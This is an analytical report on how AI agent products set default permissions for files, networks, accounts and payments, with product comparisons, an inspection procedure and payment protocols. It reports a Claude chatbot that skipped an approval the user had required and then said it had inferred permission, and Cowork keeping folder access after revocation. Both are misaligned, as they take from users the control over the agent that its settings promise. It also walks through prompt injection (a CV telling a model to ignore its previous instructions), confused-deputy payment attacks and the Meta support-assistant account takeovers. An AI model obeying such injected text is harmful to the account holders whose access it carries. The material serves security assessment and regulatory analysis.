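# Default permissions in AI agent products: who should set them and how regulators should treat them

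## What a default permission is and which companies can set it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Besides explaining how to file an expense claim, as a chatbot can, an agent can read the receipts, fill in the form and submit it. To do this, it needs access to resources such as a folder of photographs, a mailbox, the company's expense system and sometimes a bank account. Its default permissions are what it may do with these resources before the user or an administrator changes any setting. A company chooses the defaults, and they apply to everyone who never opens the settings page.

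More than one company can influence a default permission. The model developer trains the language model, and the platform provider builds the agent product around that model and releases it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, do both jobs, while many other firms build agents on a model they rent. A deployer is an organisation that puts an agent to work for its staff or customers. The companies whose services the agent uses, such as email, file storage or banking, also have influence. The link that lets the agent act in one of these services is called a connector (vendors also say "app" or "plugin"). Someone using an agent at home has no deployer, so the platform provider's choices apply to them directly.

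### How an agent acts

A language model cannot open a file or send a payment on its own. It produces output that other software must act on. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes this process in five steps. The application, meaning the ordinary software around the model, sends the model the user's request and a list of tools it could use. The model returns a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as the weather tool with "Paris" as the place. The application runs the tool, then sends the result back to the model. The model writes an answer or returns another call, and the process repeats until the task ends.

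An application can check permissions after it receives a tool call and before it runs the tool. It compares the call with its settings, then runs it, refuses it or stops to ask the user. This check is optional, so a developer can also write an application that runs every call it receives.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with an ordinary computer. The model corresponds to the person at the keyboard, and the software around it corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls which programs may access which files. The comparison is useful mainly because it treats the model as untrusted. Anyone can type a command to delete the payroll folder, but the kernel deletes it only if that person has permission.

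The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts: the model, its instructions and guardrails, its tools, and the environment it runs in. It warns that even a well-trained model can be exploited if any of the other parts is too permissive. The same agent can reach different data on a laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

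### Four meanings of "the agent can't do that"

When a vendor says that its agent cannot send money without permission, the sentence might describe any of four quite different safeguards.

A default permission might mean that training has taught the model to refuse. The model developer controls this training, which makes certain outputs unlikely. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes training, which shapes what an agent tends to do, from the environment, which limits what it can reach. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that training reduces how often a model proposes unauthorised actions. But they reject it as the only safeguard, because compliance is probabilistic and a model's refusal leaves no auditable record of a policy decision. Written instructions belong in this category too.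 An instruction never to pay anyone without asking is guidance, and Pirch and colleagues point out that later text in the conversation can override it.

A second possibility is that the software will not run the call, perhaps because the product has no payment tool or an administrator has switched it off. A sandbox similarly limits which files and internet addresses the agent can reach. The operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside the real one) enforces those limits. If the payroll folder is outside the sandbox, the agent cannot reach it, however the request is worded.

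The vendor might instead mean that the user must approve an action through a prompt before the agent takes it. Some products can replace the user's approval with an automatic reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks actions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found such reviewers in products from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Because an automatic reviewer is a model, its decisions are probabilistic, like the refusals that training produces.

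Or the connected service might reject the request. An email host or a bank runs its own check on the agent's credential. The credential is often a token issued under OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The token grants permissions called "scopes", such as reading files. Surapani and colleagues note that this scope does not specify which documents the task concerns, what the agent will use them for or when the task is over.

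OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* treats the connected service's approval, the OAuth scopes and ChatGPT's own action settings as separate checks. Granting a scope does not switch on a new action in ChatGPT, and a stricter ChatGPT policy on future actions does not withdraw consent that the service has already recorded. In ChatGPT's menus, "permission" refers to when the product asks the user first, and OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* adds that these settings give an app no new access. A user can therefore choose the most cautious setting while the connection still holds a token with wide powers.

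### Rules for everyone and rules for one person

Michael and Roesner also distinguish product-level permissions, which are the same for every user of a product, from user-level permissions, which follow what a particular person wants. Their example is a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This seemingly sensible rule doesn't suit a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, or one who never wants their passport number to leave their machine.

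A default permission usually begins as a product-level rule. If the product offers a setting, users can replace the rule with their own; otherwise, the default is effectively permanent. A deployer can set a policy that binds everyone in its organisation, which is broader than one user's setting but narrower than a product-level rule. Platform providers also set different defaults for different types of customer. OpenAI, for example, turns apps on by default for its Business plan but leaves most new apps off for Enterprise and Edu customers.

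### One invoice, six settings

Suppose an office manager types "pay this invoice from my inbox" into an agent that her employer provides. At least four parties control settings that apply to her request.

| What happens | Setting involved | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The model interprets the request and proposes a mailbox search | Training, plus standing instructions | Model developer for training; platform provider and deployer for instructions |
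| The software looks for an email tool | Whether the email connector is on, and for which staff | Platform provider picks the starting value; deployer changes it |
| The email service releases the message | Scopes in the token, and the manager's own rights in the mailbox | Email service defines the scopes; user or the employer's email administrator grants them |
| The agent opens the attached invoice | Sandbox limits on files and internet addresses | Platform provider builds the limits; deployer or user adjusts them where the product allows |
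| The model proposes a payment, with payee and amount | Whether payment actions are on, and whether a prompt or an automatic reviewer stands in the way | Platform provider picks the starting value; deployer can fix it; user answers any prompt |
| The bank receives the instruction | Token scopes, spending limits, the bank's own confirmation step | Bank, and the account holder within the bank's rules |

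The office manager controls little of this. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, members of a managed workspace may see only approval prompts governed by the workspace's policy, while personal users may get a permissions menu. If she uses an agent that a colleague built and shared in a ChatGPT workspace, that colleague, whose identity she may not know, sets which actions the agent can take and when it asks for approval.

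The deployer's role can also be split between two people. For some actions in Microsoft's email and file services, OpenAI requires an administrator of the ChatGPT workspace to enable the action and an administrator of Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity system, to grant the underlying permission for the whole organisation. The Entra administrator can't select individual permissions on the confirmation screen and can only accept or cancel the whole request. To grant fewer permissions, an administrator first has to remove some from the request in ChatGPT.

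The payment step has the most points where an agent's action can be stopped. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes how some ChatGPT plugins let the user review and confirm a financial transaction. A bank can also add its own confirmation. These checks protect the account only if somebody has turned them on and the person or program deciding can tell a good payment from a bad one, which is harder than it looks.

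### How a harmless request goes wrong

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate whose CV will be scored by a recruiter's system. The candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model does so. David C explains that this can happen because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data, but predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers dealt with SQL injection, an older attack that inserts database commands into web forms, by making databases keep the two separate. He doubts that anyone will manage the same for language models, and recommends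 designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

The damage from a successful attack depends on a much older problem, the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a trusted program into using its access on behalf of a person who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's 1988 account of an incident at the computing company Tymshare, gave the problem its name. A compiler there (a program that translates code) let users name a file to receive its debugging output. It also had permission to write in its own directory, where the company kept its billing records. A user gave the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from both its user and its own permissions, and had no way of keeping the two apart. The code had been correct when his colleagues wrote it, and he concludes that it went wrong on the day they gave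 the compiler the extra access.

An agent with a mailbox and a payment tool is in the compiler's position, but strangers can also write to it. Surapani and colleagues describe how this could go wrong. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the job to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can confirm that the caller is genuine, but it has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment.

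The user in this story asked for nothing risky, so advice to be careful about what to ask an agent would not have helped. The outcome depended on the payment access the agents already had. If they had been able to read the mailbox but not pay or send anything, the same hidden text could at worst have spoiled the summary.

Attackers have already exploited a deputy of this kind at scale, without using hidden text. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that in May 2026, instructions circulated on Telegram for taking over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. A video from the hackers showed one of them asking the assistant to link an account to a new email address. The assistant then sent that address a code that allowed a password reset. Meta later reported 20,225 compromised accounts in a filing in the US state of Maine, according to GB News' *'Massive exploit' of Meta AI chatbot*.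 The hackers said the trick failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The account system enforced that check, so nothing typed to the assistant could bypass it.

The standard remedy is least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its task needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. David C passes on a stricter rule of thumb, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whichever party's text it is processing. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email would have only the privileges one would give a stranger.

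Applied strictly, that rule would also stop the office manager's agent from paying her invoice, because the invoice arrived in an email from outside. Every cautious default blocks some useful work in this way. People want agents that can act across many services without step-by-step direction, and Surapani and colleagues observe that this flexibility tempts developers to grant broad access at the start. A product is secure by default when its maker ships it with protective settings that the user must act to weaken. For the invoice agent, that could mean payments stay off until somebody turns them on. The office manager would then lose a few minutes or give up on the feature, but a colleague who only wanted summaries would not be exposed to a risk she did not know about.

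Somebody has to make that trade-off for people who will never look at the setting. The table above lists several candidates, each of which can change some of the settings but not all of them. In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) agree that agents fall under existing rules on data protection, consumer rights, finance and communications. But that does not settle whether a payment tool may be switched on by default. Who should choose these settings, and what should regulators require of them?

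## Finding out what an agent can read, change and reach on first use

An agent's default permissions can change within months. In March 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked the user before every file write and every command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By 24 November, Anthropic was documenting a different default, in which an automatic reviewer decides on most risky actions and the user sees few prompts. An employer that approved Claude Code in the spring because of its prompts would need to review that decision.

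Anyone choosing an agent for an office, or writing a rule about agents, has to find out the defaults of a particular version on a particular day. The vendor's documentation is the place to start, but it goes out of date and leaves gaps, so they also have to test the agent.

### An inspection in five steps

This procedure builds on the one Michael and Roesner used to test commercial agents. They adapted the walkthrough method, a way of studying an app by working through its screens as a user would.

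1. Install the product on a clean machine with a new account, and write down the version, the subscription plan and the date.
2. Read the vendor's documentation, note every default it gives, and compare these with the settings menus.
3. Ask the agent to attempt a fixed list of actions, starting a new session for each setting.
4. Log which actions run without a prompt, which produce one and which fail.
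5. Revoke each permission granted along the way, then request the same actions again.

Testing on a clean machine matters because old settings survive updates. Claude Code keeps a starting mode that the user chose earlier, so a developer who tests it on her own laptop may record her own earlier choice instead of the default. In September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, even the first session after a new installation could start in Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most actions. This happened when the program had not yet downloaded its feature flags, the remote switches that a vendor uses to turn features on. A tester who ran only one session could have recorded a stricter default than users got from then on.

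The choice of folder can also affect the result. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, checks at launch whether the folder is under version control, meaning that a tool such as Git tracks its history. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommended editing rights for version-controlled folders and read-only access for others, so a tester needs to try both kinds.

A workable list of actions for the third step is:

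- read a file in the working folder, where the user starts the agent
- read a decoy file somewhere else, such as the home folder
- create, change and delete files in the working folder
- change and delete a decoy file outside it
- fetch a page from a web address that the tester controls
- send a short text to that address
- in a test mailbox, read a message, write a draft and send it to a second test account.

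Each decoy should contain an invented phrase that the tester can search for later.

The tester should request each file and web action by two different routes. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, covers only shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that a sandbox rule against reading a folder does not stop the agent's built-in tool for opening files. The sandbox's limit on web addresses likewise does not apply to the built-in tool for fetching pages. Someone who tested only shell commands would wrongly conclude that the agent could not read the folder.

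The log should not depend on the agent's own account of what it did. The tester's web server will show whether a request arrived, and the decoys will show whether anything changed. Codex can also export each approval decision, including whether it came from the user or a configuration setting, but only if someone turns the export on. In Claude Code, a debug file records when an action goes to the automatic reviewer.

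If an action fails, the tester has to find out whether the sandbox blocked it or the model declined to try it. Codex has a command that runs any instruction inside its sandbox without involving the model. In Claude Code, the tester has to ask the agent to run the command, because commands that the user types directly usually run outside the sandbox.

For the last step, Michael and Roesner revoked access, repeated their requests, and checked whether the menus still listed that access. Reopening an old session is also worthwhile, as their test of Claude Cowork showed.

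### Codex starts inside a boundary

In June 2026, Codex running on a user's own computer could edit files and run commands in the working folder without asking. A sandbox kept those commands off the internet and stopped them from writing outside the working folder and the computer's temporary folders. Codex had to ask before it edited a file elsewhere or ran a command that needed the internet. Even inside the working folder, the sandbox kept some items read-only, including the project's Git history and Codex's configuration folder.

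Text from the web could still reach the agent with the network off, because Codex had a search tool that returned stored results from OpenAI's index of web pages instead of visiting live sites. OpenAI believed this reduced the risk of prompt injection, but that users should still treat the results as untrusted.

OpenAI is precise about Codex's limits on writing and network access, but about reading it says only that Codex can read files in the working directory automatically. OpenAI's *Permissions*, from July 2026, describes a test feature that lets users deny access to sensitive places such as the folder for SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to servers. Users would have little need for this feature if the default already blocked such reads. Putting a decoy file in the home folder and asking Codex to read it would show whether the default allows reads there.

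Codex sends approval requests to the user by default. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* told users to select "Approve for me" to use its automatic reviewer, called auto-review, instead. Auto-review reviews only requests that would otherwise have paused for the user's approval, so it adds no check on routine work inside the sandbox. If it fails or times out, the action does not go ahead.

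ChatGPT's desktop app uses the same permissions. According to OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language page on permissions from September 2026, a new user of the app sees only the mode that asks for approval. To use auto-review or full access, the user must first enable it in the app's general settings and then select it from the menu. Full access lets the agent edit any file on the computer and use the internet without approval. A Codex user at the command line can turn on the same access with one option, `--yolo`.

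Some of the June documentation is already out of date. It lists an approval policy called `untrusted`, under which Codex asked before running any command outside a set it recognised as safe. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a practitioner's blog post from the end of August, reports that OpenAI has retired this policy. OpenAI also removed `--full-auto`, a shortcut for working in the sandbox without approval prompts. The option never appeared in the program's help text, but it was widely used in scripts because it was the easiest way to let the agent run. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists a newer version, 0.169.1, dated 18 November. The September page still gives asking as the default, but it predates this version, so a team installing it should repeat the tests.

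### Claude Code starts with an automatic reviewer

Anthropic made auto mode, its automatic reviewer, the default in stages. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) set 14 August as the starting date for individual subscribers and the Team plan. By 24 November, auto mode was the starting mode on every plan for people using version 2.1.283 or later in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode. So do scripts that run Claude Code unattended without setting a mode. In those scripts, Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless someone has approved it in advance.

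In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules the user or administrator has written to allow, block or ask about particular actions. It then allows most reads and most edits in the working folder. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

By default, the reviewer blocks the agent from downloading code from the internet and running it, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It lets the agent make web requests that only fetch information, install software that the project already lists as a requirement, and upload changes to most branches (parallel versions) of the project, including the main one. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

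Read access is much broader than write access. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files anywhere on the computer, but it asks the user for permission the first time it uses a built-in file tool outside the working folder. If the user chooses to keep allowing such reads, it never asks again. Another answer blocks them in every later session. The user can therefore decide with one click, probably in the middle of another task, whether the agent may read the tax returns in the next folder.

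Claude Code also has a sandbox, but in October 2026 it was off by default and did not work directly on Windows. In May, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands could write only in the working folder but could read almost the whole computer. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if it can't start, for example because a component is missing. The agent may also, by default, retry a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. In auto mode the reviewer, not the user, decides whether to allow the retry. Administrators can change both defaults.

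The difference from Codex is clearest when an attack succeeds in manipulating the agent, for example when hidden text in a web page leads it to try to upload a private file. Codex's defaults would block the upload, because network access is off, and ask the user whether to allow it. Claude Code's defaults would block it only if the reviewer classified it as harmful. The reviewer might catch such uploads more reliably than a tired user, but nobody can predict its decision from the settings. On 19 November, Anthropic described the reviewer as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary".

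A typed instruction is no substitute for a setting either. If the user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not upload its changes, the reviewer treats this as a reason to block uploads. But the reviewer rereads the conversation each time to find the instruction, so the restriction is lost if Claude Code removes that message when it shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a rule in the settings for anyone who needs a guarantee.

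Users can return to Manual mode by pressing Shift+Tab, or make it their default in a settings file. They can also remove nearly all the checks by starting the program with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Claude Code ignores a project's own settings file if it selects auto mode or the mode that skips checks, so a downloaded project can't turn on either one.

### What Michael and Roesner found when they tried five agents

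Michael and Roesner ran their tests in late May and early June 2026, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini. They tested two chatbots (Claude and ChatGPT), two desktop agents (Claude Cowork and Codex) and ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a web browser on a remote computer. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account made for the experiment and the desktop agents access to a local folder. They then asked the products to do ordinary tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, under each available setting.

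Their most troubling result came from the Claude chatbot, which offered the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's console, where developers can inspect a web page's activity, showed that the request was tagged `approvalRequired: false`. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

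They conclude that Claude sometimes uses an automatic reviewer under this setting without telling the user. The console record is good evidence that the product did not require approval. The chatbot's explanation is weaker evidence for the reason, since a model can give a plausible but wrong account of its own behaviour. An unsent draft also does little harm. But the user had picked a setting whose name implied a prompt, and had no way to get one every time, because the only stricter setting blocked the action completely.

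Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, the researchers found no way to withdraw that access within the app. A new session started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions stayed in the app's history, and the agent could still access the folder if someone reopened one. This contradicted the app's own warning, which the researchers photographed. As far as they could tell, a user could end the access permanently only through the operating system's controls, if any existed, or by uninstalling the app.

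Their classification of the agents places Cowork partly in a category with no known enforcement mechanism, where a limit holds only if the agent complies.

In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers could not set permissions for the remote browser, so they could not approve or deny its actions. The browser freely did things, such as opening Gmail, that ChatGPT needed permission to do when working locally. In ordinary chats, ChatGPT asked them to approve every action that had a permission attached, and they found no way to turn this off or approve an action in advance. ChatGPT also refused to send an email they had written to look like a prompt injection, which suggests that its automatic checks were adding restrictions.

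Codex was the most transparent. Its automatic reviewer was off by default and had its own visible setting, and users could switch it off again at any time. But it applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not, for example, let it review web requests while keeping personal control over deletions.

Michael and Roesner observe that the products tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that the user could barely see or control, with little in between. They compared the products with 21 research proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, and found that none of the proposals combined little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. Most of the commercial products let users change permissions later, while only six of the proposals clearly did.

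Some of these results have probably changed. By September 2026, OpenAI listed an option called "Allow read actions" for some ChatGPT users, which lets the chatbot read from a connected app without asking each time. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in "most Claude apps" on its individual and Team plans. A new test of Cowork should start by checking which mode it opens in.

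### The defaults side by side

The table gives each product's permissions before the user changes anything. Codex is the open-source entry, so outsiders can read its code and check how it enforces these limits.

| Product | Source and date | Reading | Writing | Network | What triggers a prompt | How to switch protection off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex in a terminal | OpenAI, June 2026 | Files in the working folder; access elsewhere needs testing | Working folder and temporary folders | Off for commands; search uses stored pages | Editing elsewhere or using the internet | Start with `--yolo` |
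| ChatGPT desktop app | OpenAI, September 2026 | Files in its workspace; access elsewhere needs testing | Files in its workspace | Only with approval | Going outside the workspace or using the internet | Enable full access in settings, then select it |
| Claude Code in a terminal | Anthropic, November 2026 | Whole computer, after one question | Working folder; elsewhere if the reviewer approves | On, with the reviewer checking requests | First read outside the folder; repeated blocks; rules the user has written | Start with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` |
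| Claude Cowork | Michael and Roesner, May to June 2026 | Folders the user has granted | Folders the user has granted | Not reported | Folder access; deleting files | Not reported; users could not withdraw access in the app |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Michael and Roesner, May to June 2026 | Websites, including Gmail | Actions on websites | On, through a remote browser | No permission settings found | No permission settings found |

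Snowflake, a data storage company, sells a coding agent called CoCo that also offers an automatic reviewer. But in June 2026, Snowflake's *Permission modes* warned that CoCo runs programs on a user's own machine without a sandbox.

### What an inspection can miss

An inspection can more easily prove that an agent does something than that it never will, because a model can respond differently to the same request. Michael and Roesner needed only a few repetitions to show that Claude could skip a prompt. But if runs are independent, an agent that skips the prompt 26% of the time would still ask for approval every time in about one of every 20 sets of ten tests. A few tests are more informative when the operating system enforces a limit, since the outcome doesn't depend on the model's response.

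The tests also use friendly requests, so they show what an agent will do for its user. A separate test would be needed to show how it responds to instructions from a malicious web page.

Vendors can also change a product without the user installing anything. Anthropic can turn off auto mode from its own servers, and sessions then start in Manual mode. It has also been moving the reviewer's work onto those servers, a few types of session at a time. Two people with the same version of Claude Code could therefore get different results on the same day. Michael and Roesner acknowledge that they could not see inside the closed products and that their findings describe one moment in a fast-changing market.

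Their sample also covers only two companies. A survey of 18 products by Zhang and Wang, which Michael and Roesner summarise, provides some wider evidence for web agents. It found overly coarse permissions and missing or deceptive options for revoking access. It also found that the permission a user selected on screen could differ from the one that took effect. Cowork's problem with old sessions may well be common.

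### Why the defaults differ

Where an agent runs explains part of the difference. On a user's own computer, it runs alongside private files, so the vendor has to decide how much of the disk to expose. A cloud agent starts on a machine with none of those files. In June 2026, OpenAI's cloud version of Codex could use the internet while it installed the software for a task. It then removed passwords and other secrets and, by default, went offline before the agent began work. In November, Anthropic's cloud sessions ran in a virtual machine with a default list of permitted internet addresses, and kept the user's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub outside that machine.

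Remote execution protects the user's disk, but not the accounts that the agent can open through a browser. This may be why OpenAI's browsing defaults differed so much between Codex and agent mode. In May 2026, OpenAI required Codex to get approval before visiting a new website. In September, Codex could also use deeper browser controls, such as inspecting network traffic, only if the user had switched them on and approved their use on a website. These rules apply when Codex works in the user's own Chrome browser or one built into the app. Agent mode's remote browser had no comparable settings in Michael and Roesner's tests, although a stranger's instructions could do as much damage in a Gmail account through that browser.

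The intended user matters as well. Vendors can expect a programmer to read the warning in an option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and to install the extra components that Claude Code's sandbox needs on Linux. The sandbox also conflicts with some common programming tools, including Docker, so it could be a frustrating default even for experts. ChatGPT's desktop app has a broader audience, which would explain why it hides its riskiest mode until the user looks for it. But the intended audience can't explain everything, since agent mode is also for general users and gave them the least control of all.

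The strongest pressure to remove approval prompts comes from the wish to let agents finish long tasks alone. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex users previously had to either approve actions frequently or remove the interruptions and lose oversight. Anthropic likewise noted in March that, under its old default, nobody could start a large task and walk away. In August it reported that Team and Enterprise customers using auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review than others. These customers had chosen auto mode, so some of them may simply have been heavier users. Still, such a figure gives a vendor a commercial reason to remove prompts, and Anthropic could add the safety argument that people approve nearly all of them anyway.

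OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted fewer interruptions but chose different defaults. OpenAI lets Codex work freely inside a sandbox and has it ask the user before acting outside. For its own staff, OpenAI also lets everyday actions run freely and stops riskier ones for review, but it uses the automatic reviewer. Anthropic leaves the sandbox off by default and has its automatic reviewer make far more of the decisions. Users don't have to set up a sandbox and the agent can use more of the computer, but their protection depends much more on a model's judgement.

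## Setting an agent's access to payments and accounts

An agent's mistaken payment is harder to reverse than a deleted file, which a programmer can often restore from the project's history. The user may have to persuade the shop, the bank or the agent's maker that something went wrong. Payment defaults therefore have to settle whether an agent can spend, how much, for how long, and what evidence will exist if the user later denies having agreed.

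### Five ways to let an agent pay

The oldest way to give an agent access to payments needs no new technology. If a user has saved a card in a browser or a shop account, an agent that controls the browser can click the "buy" button as the user would.

The other methods can give the agent narrower access than the card does. A delegated payment token stands in for the card and works only within set limits. A signed mandate is a digital document that records what the agent may buy and is signed with a key on the user's device. A bank connection lets an authorised company send payments from the user's account. A cryptocurrency wallet lets the agent sign transfers with a digital key.

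| Method | What the user authorises | How much and how long | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored card | Nothing specific; the agent inherits the user's own access | Up to the card's limit, until the card expires or the user removes it | Remove the card from the browser and each shop account, or freeze it |
| Delegated token | Usually one purchase | Up to a maximum amount, often for minutes | Disconnect the agent, or let the token expire |
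| Signed mandate | One basket, or a description of acceptable purchases | The basket's price or the stated conditions, until an expiry date | Let it expire, or withdraw the payment method behind it |
| Bank connection | One payment, or a series | One amount, or limits per payment and per period | Cancel at the bank or with the company sending the payments |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Any transfer the key can sign, or an allowance | The balance or the allowance, often with no end date | Move the money or cancel the allowance; completed transfers are final |

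A stored card is the riskiest starting point because nothing in the card details distinguishes the agent from the user. Banks in the UK and the EU often ask customers to confirm online card payments with a second proof of identity, but the rules exempt some payments, including certain small ones, so this check is not a reliable spending limit.

Bank connections can limit spending much more tightly. Under the UK's open banking standard, a customer who sets up a variable recurring payment (a series of payments whose amounts can change) agrees to a maximum for each payment and another for each period, such as a month. Cryptocurrency allowances are often looser. ERC-20, the common standard for tokens on the Ethereum network, lets an owner approve someone else to spend up to a set amount, but the approval has no expiry date.

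### How the payment protocols work

Several companies have published protocols, shared technical rules that let agents, shops and banks exchange these permissions. Google released the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. When the user is present, a purchase under the first version works as follows:

1. The user tells a shopping agent what to buy, and the agent finds a shop that sells it.
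2. The shop fills a basket and signs it, which commits the shop to those items at that price.
3. The user checks the basket on their own device and signs it too. Google calls the result a Cart Mandate.
4. The agent obtains payment details from a credentials provider, such as a digital wallet that stores the user's cards.
5. The card network and the bank receive a separate Payment Mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the user was present. The bank can then approve the payment, refuse it or ask the user for more proof.

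A user who won't be present for a purchase, such as concert tickets that go on sale at 3 a.m., signs an Intent Mandate in advance. The mandate describes what the agent may buy and when the permission ends. A shop that is unsure whether its goods match the description can ask the user to come back and confirm.

Google's first released code had a protective default: it required the user to confirm the basket unless someone turned that setting off. But it had no field for a maximum price, so any price limit would have had to go in the written description. Google planned to add more fields for purchases made while the user was absent. Anyone relying on a price limit should check whether their version stores it in a field, because ordinary software can enforce it there.

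The Agentic Commerce Protocol, published the same month by OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, focuses on checkout. The agent's software asks the shop to open a checkout session, and the shop returns the items, delivery options and total. Once the user confirms, the agent's platform sends the card details to the shop's payment company with an "allowance" that specifies one merchant, one checkout session, a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The payment company returns a token that works only within the allowance, and the shop uses it to take payment. In the first version, each token could be used only once, so a user could not give an agent a standing budget this way.

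The card networks also issue tokens. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and ties each token to a particular agent and the user's consent. In Visa Intelligent Commerce, the user approves the arrangement with a passkey (a login key stored on a device) and gives instructions. Visa then compares the payment request with those instructions. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops avoid mistaking a customer's agent for a malicious bot. The agent signs its messages to the shop, and the shop checks the signature against a public key in a directory.

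For cryptocurrency, Coinbase's x402 protocol lets a website reply to an agent's request with a price. The agent's wallet signs a transfer for that amount, and the website then releases the page or data. A person doesn't have to be involved at any step, so any spending limit has to come from the wallet.

A signed basket is strong evidence that the user accepted particular goods at a particular price. An Intent Mandate is weaker evidence that the user accepted any one purchase, because the user signs it before the agent chooses anything.

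### What Muse can do before the user sets a limit

Meta built its personal agent, Muse, for people with no technical experience. Muse can email, book travel and shop, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that Muse will check with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each purchase needs a separate approval, even if the shopper has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. If this works as Meta describes, a new user doesn't need to set a spending limit to prevent unapproved purchases. Similarly, GeekRadar reported that Google's AI search could read a user's Google Wallet, but that paying took a separate step.

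Access to accounts is less uniform. Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any. Some of Meta's retail partners let customers connect an account so that Muse can look up a booking or reorder something. At others, Muse uses the shop's website. GeekRadar points out that a shopper who sees a familiar brand on the partner list therefore learns little about how much of their history Muse can see.

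Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, where it can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. A second agent, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and asks the user for permission when needed. The Sentinel resembles the automatic reviewers in coding agents in this respect, but Meta also isolates it from Muse at the system level.

US users can let Muse make payments by connecting Link, Stripe's digital wallet. Muse can use the user's saved payment method at businesses that accept Link, of which Stripe says there are more than a million. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase.

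According to Link's help pages for agent users, the agent takes an item to the checkout and sends Link a "spend request" with a maximum amount. The user approves the request with a passkey, face scan or fingerprint, but can't use a password. Link then gives the agent a one-time card. Requests expire after 30 minutes according to one answer in the help pages, and after 10 according to another. If the user disconnects the agent, it can't request new cards, and those already issued expire.

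Link also applies its own daily spending limit, which varies with the agent and the customer's buying behaviour. Users can't raise it. Link offers the agent wallet only to people who opened their accounts in the US, Canada, Mexico, Japan or Singapore, so British Muse users may have to pay another way. GeekRadar mentions Shop Pay, which uses payment details stored with the e-commerce company Shopify.

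The weakness in this arrangement is that Link treats the user's approval as "only an approval of the proposed spend amount" and makes users responsible for everything the agent buys, even if it accidentally buys a different product from the one it showed them. GeekRadar gives the example of shoes at the correct price in the wrong size. The user has to check the item, the seller and the delivery date as well as the total.

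A test of Muse should therefore check whether it asks for approval again when a detail of an approved order changes. The test should change one detail at a time, such as the size, the seller or the delivery charge. It should also check whether Muse asks again when a free trial turns into a paid subscription.

### A £200 limit and a £180 mistake

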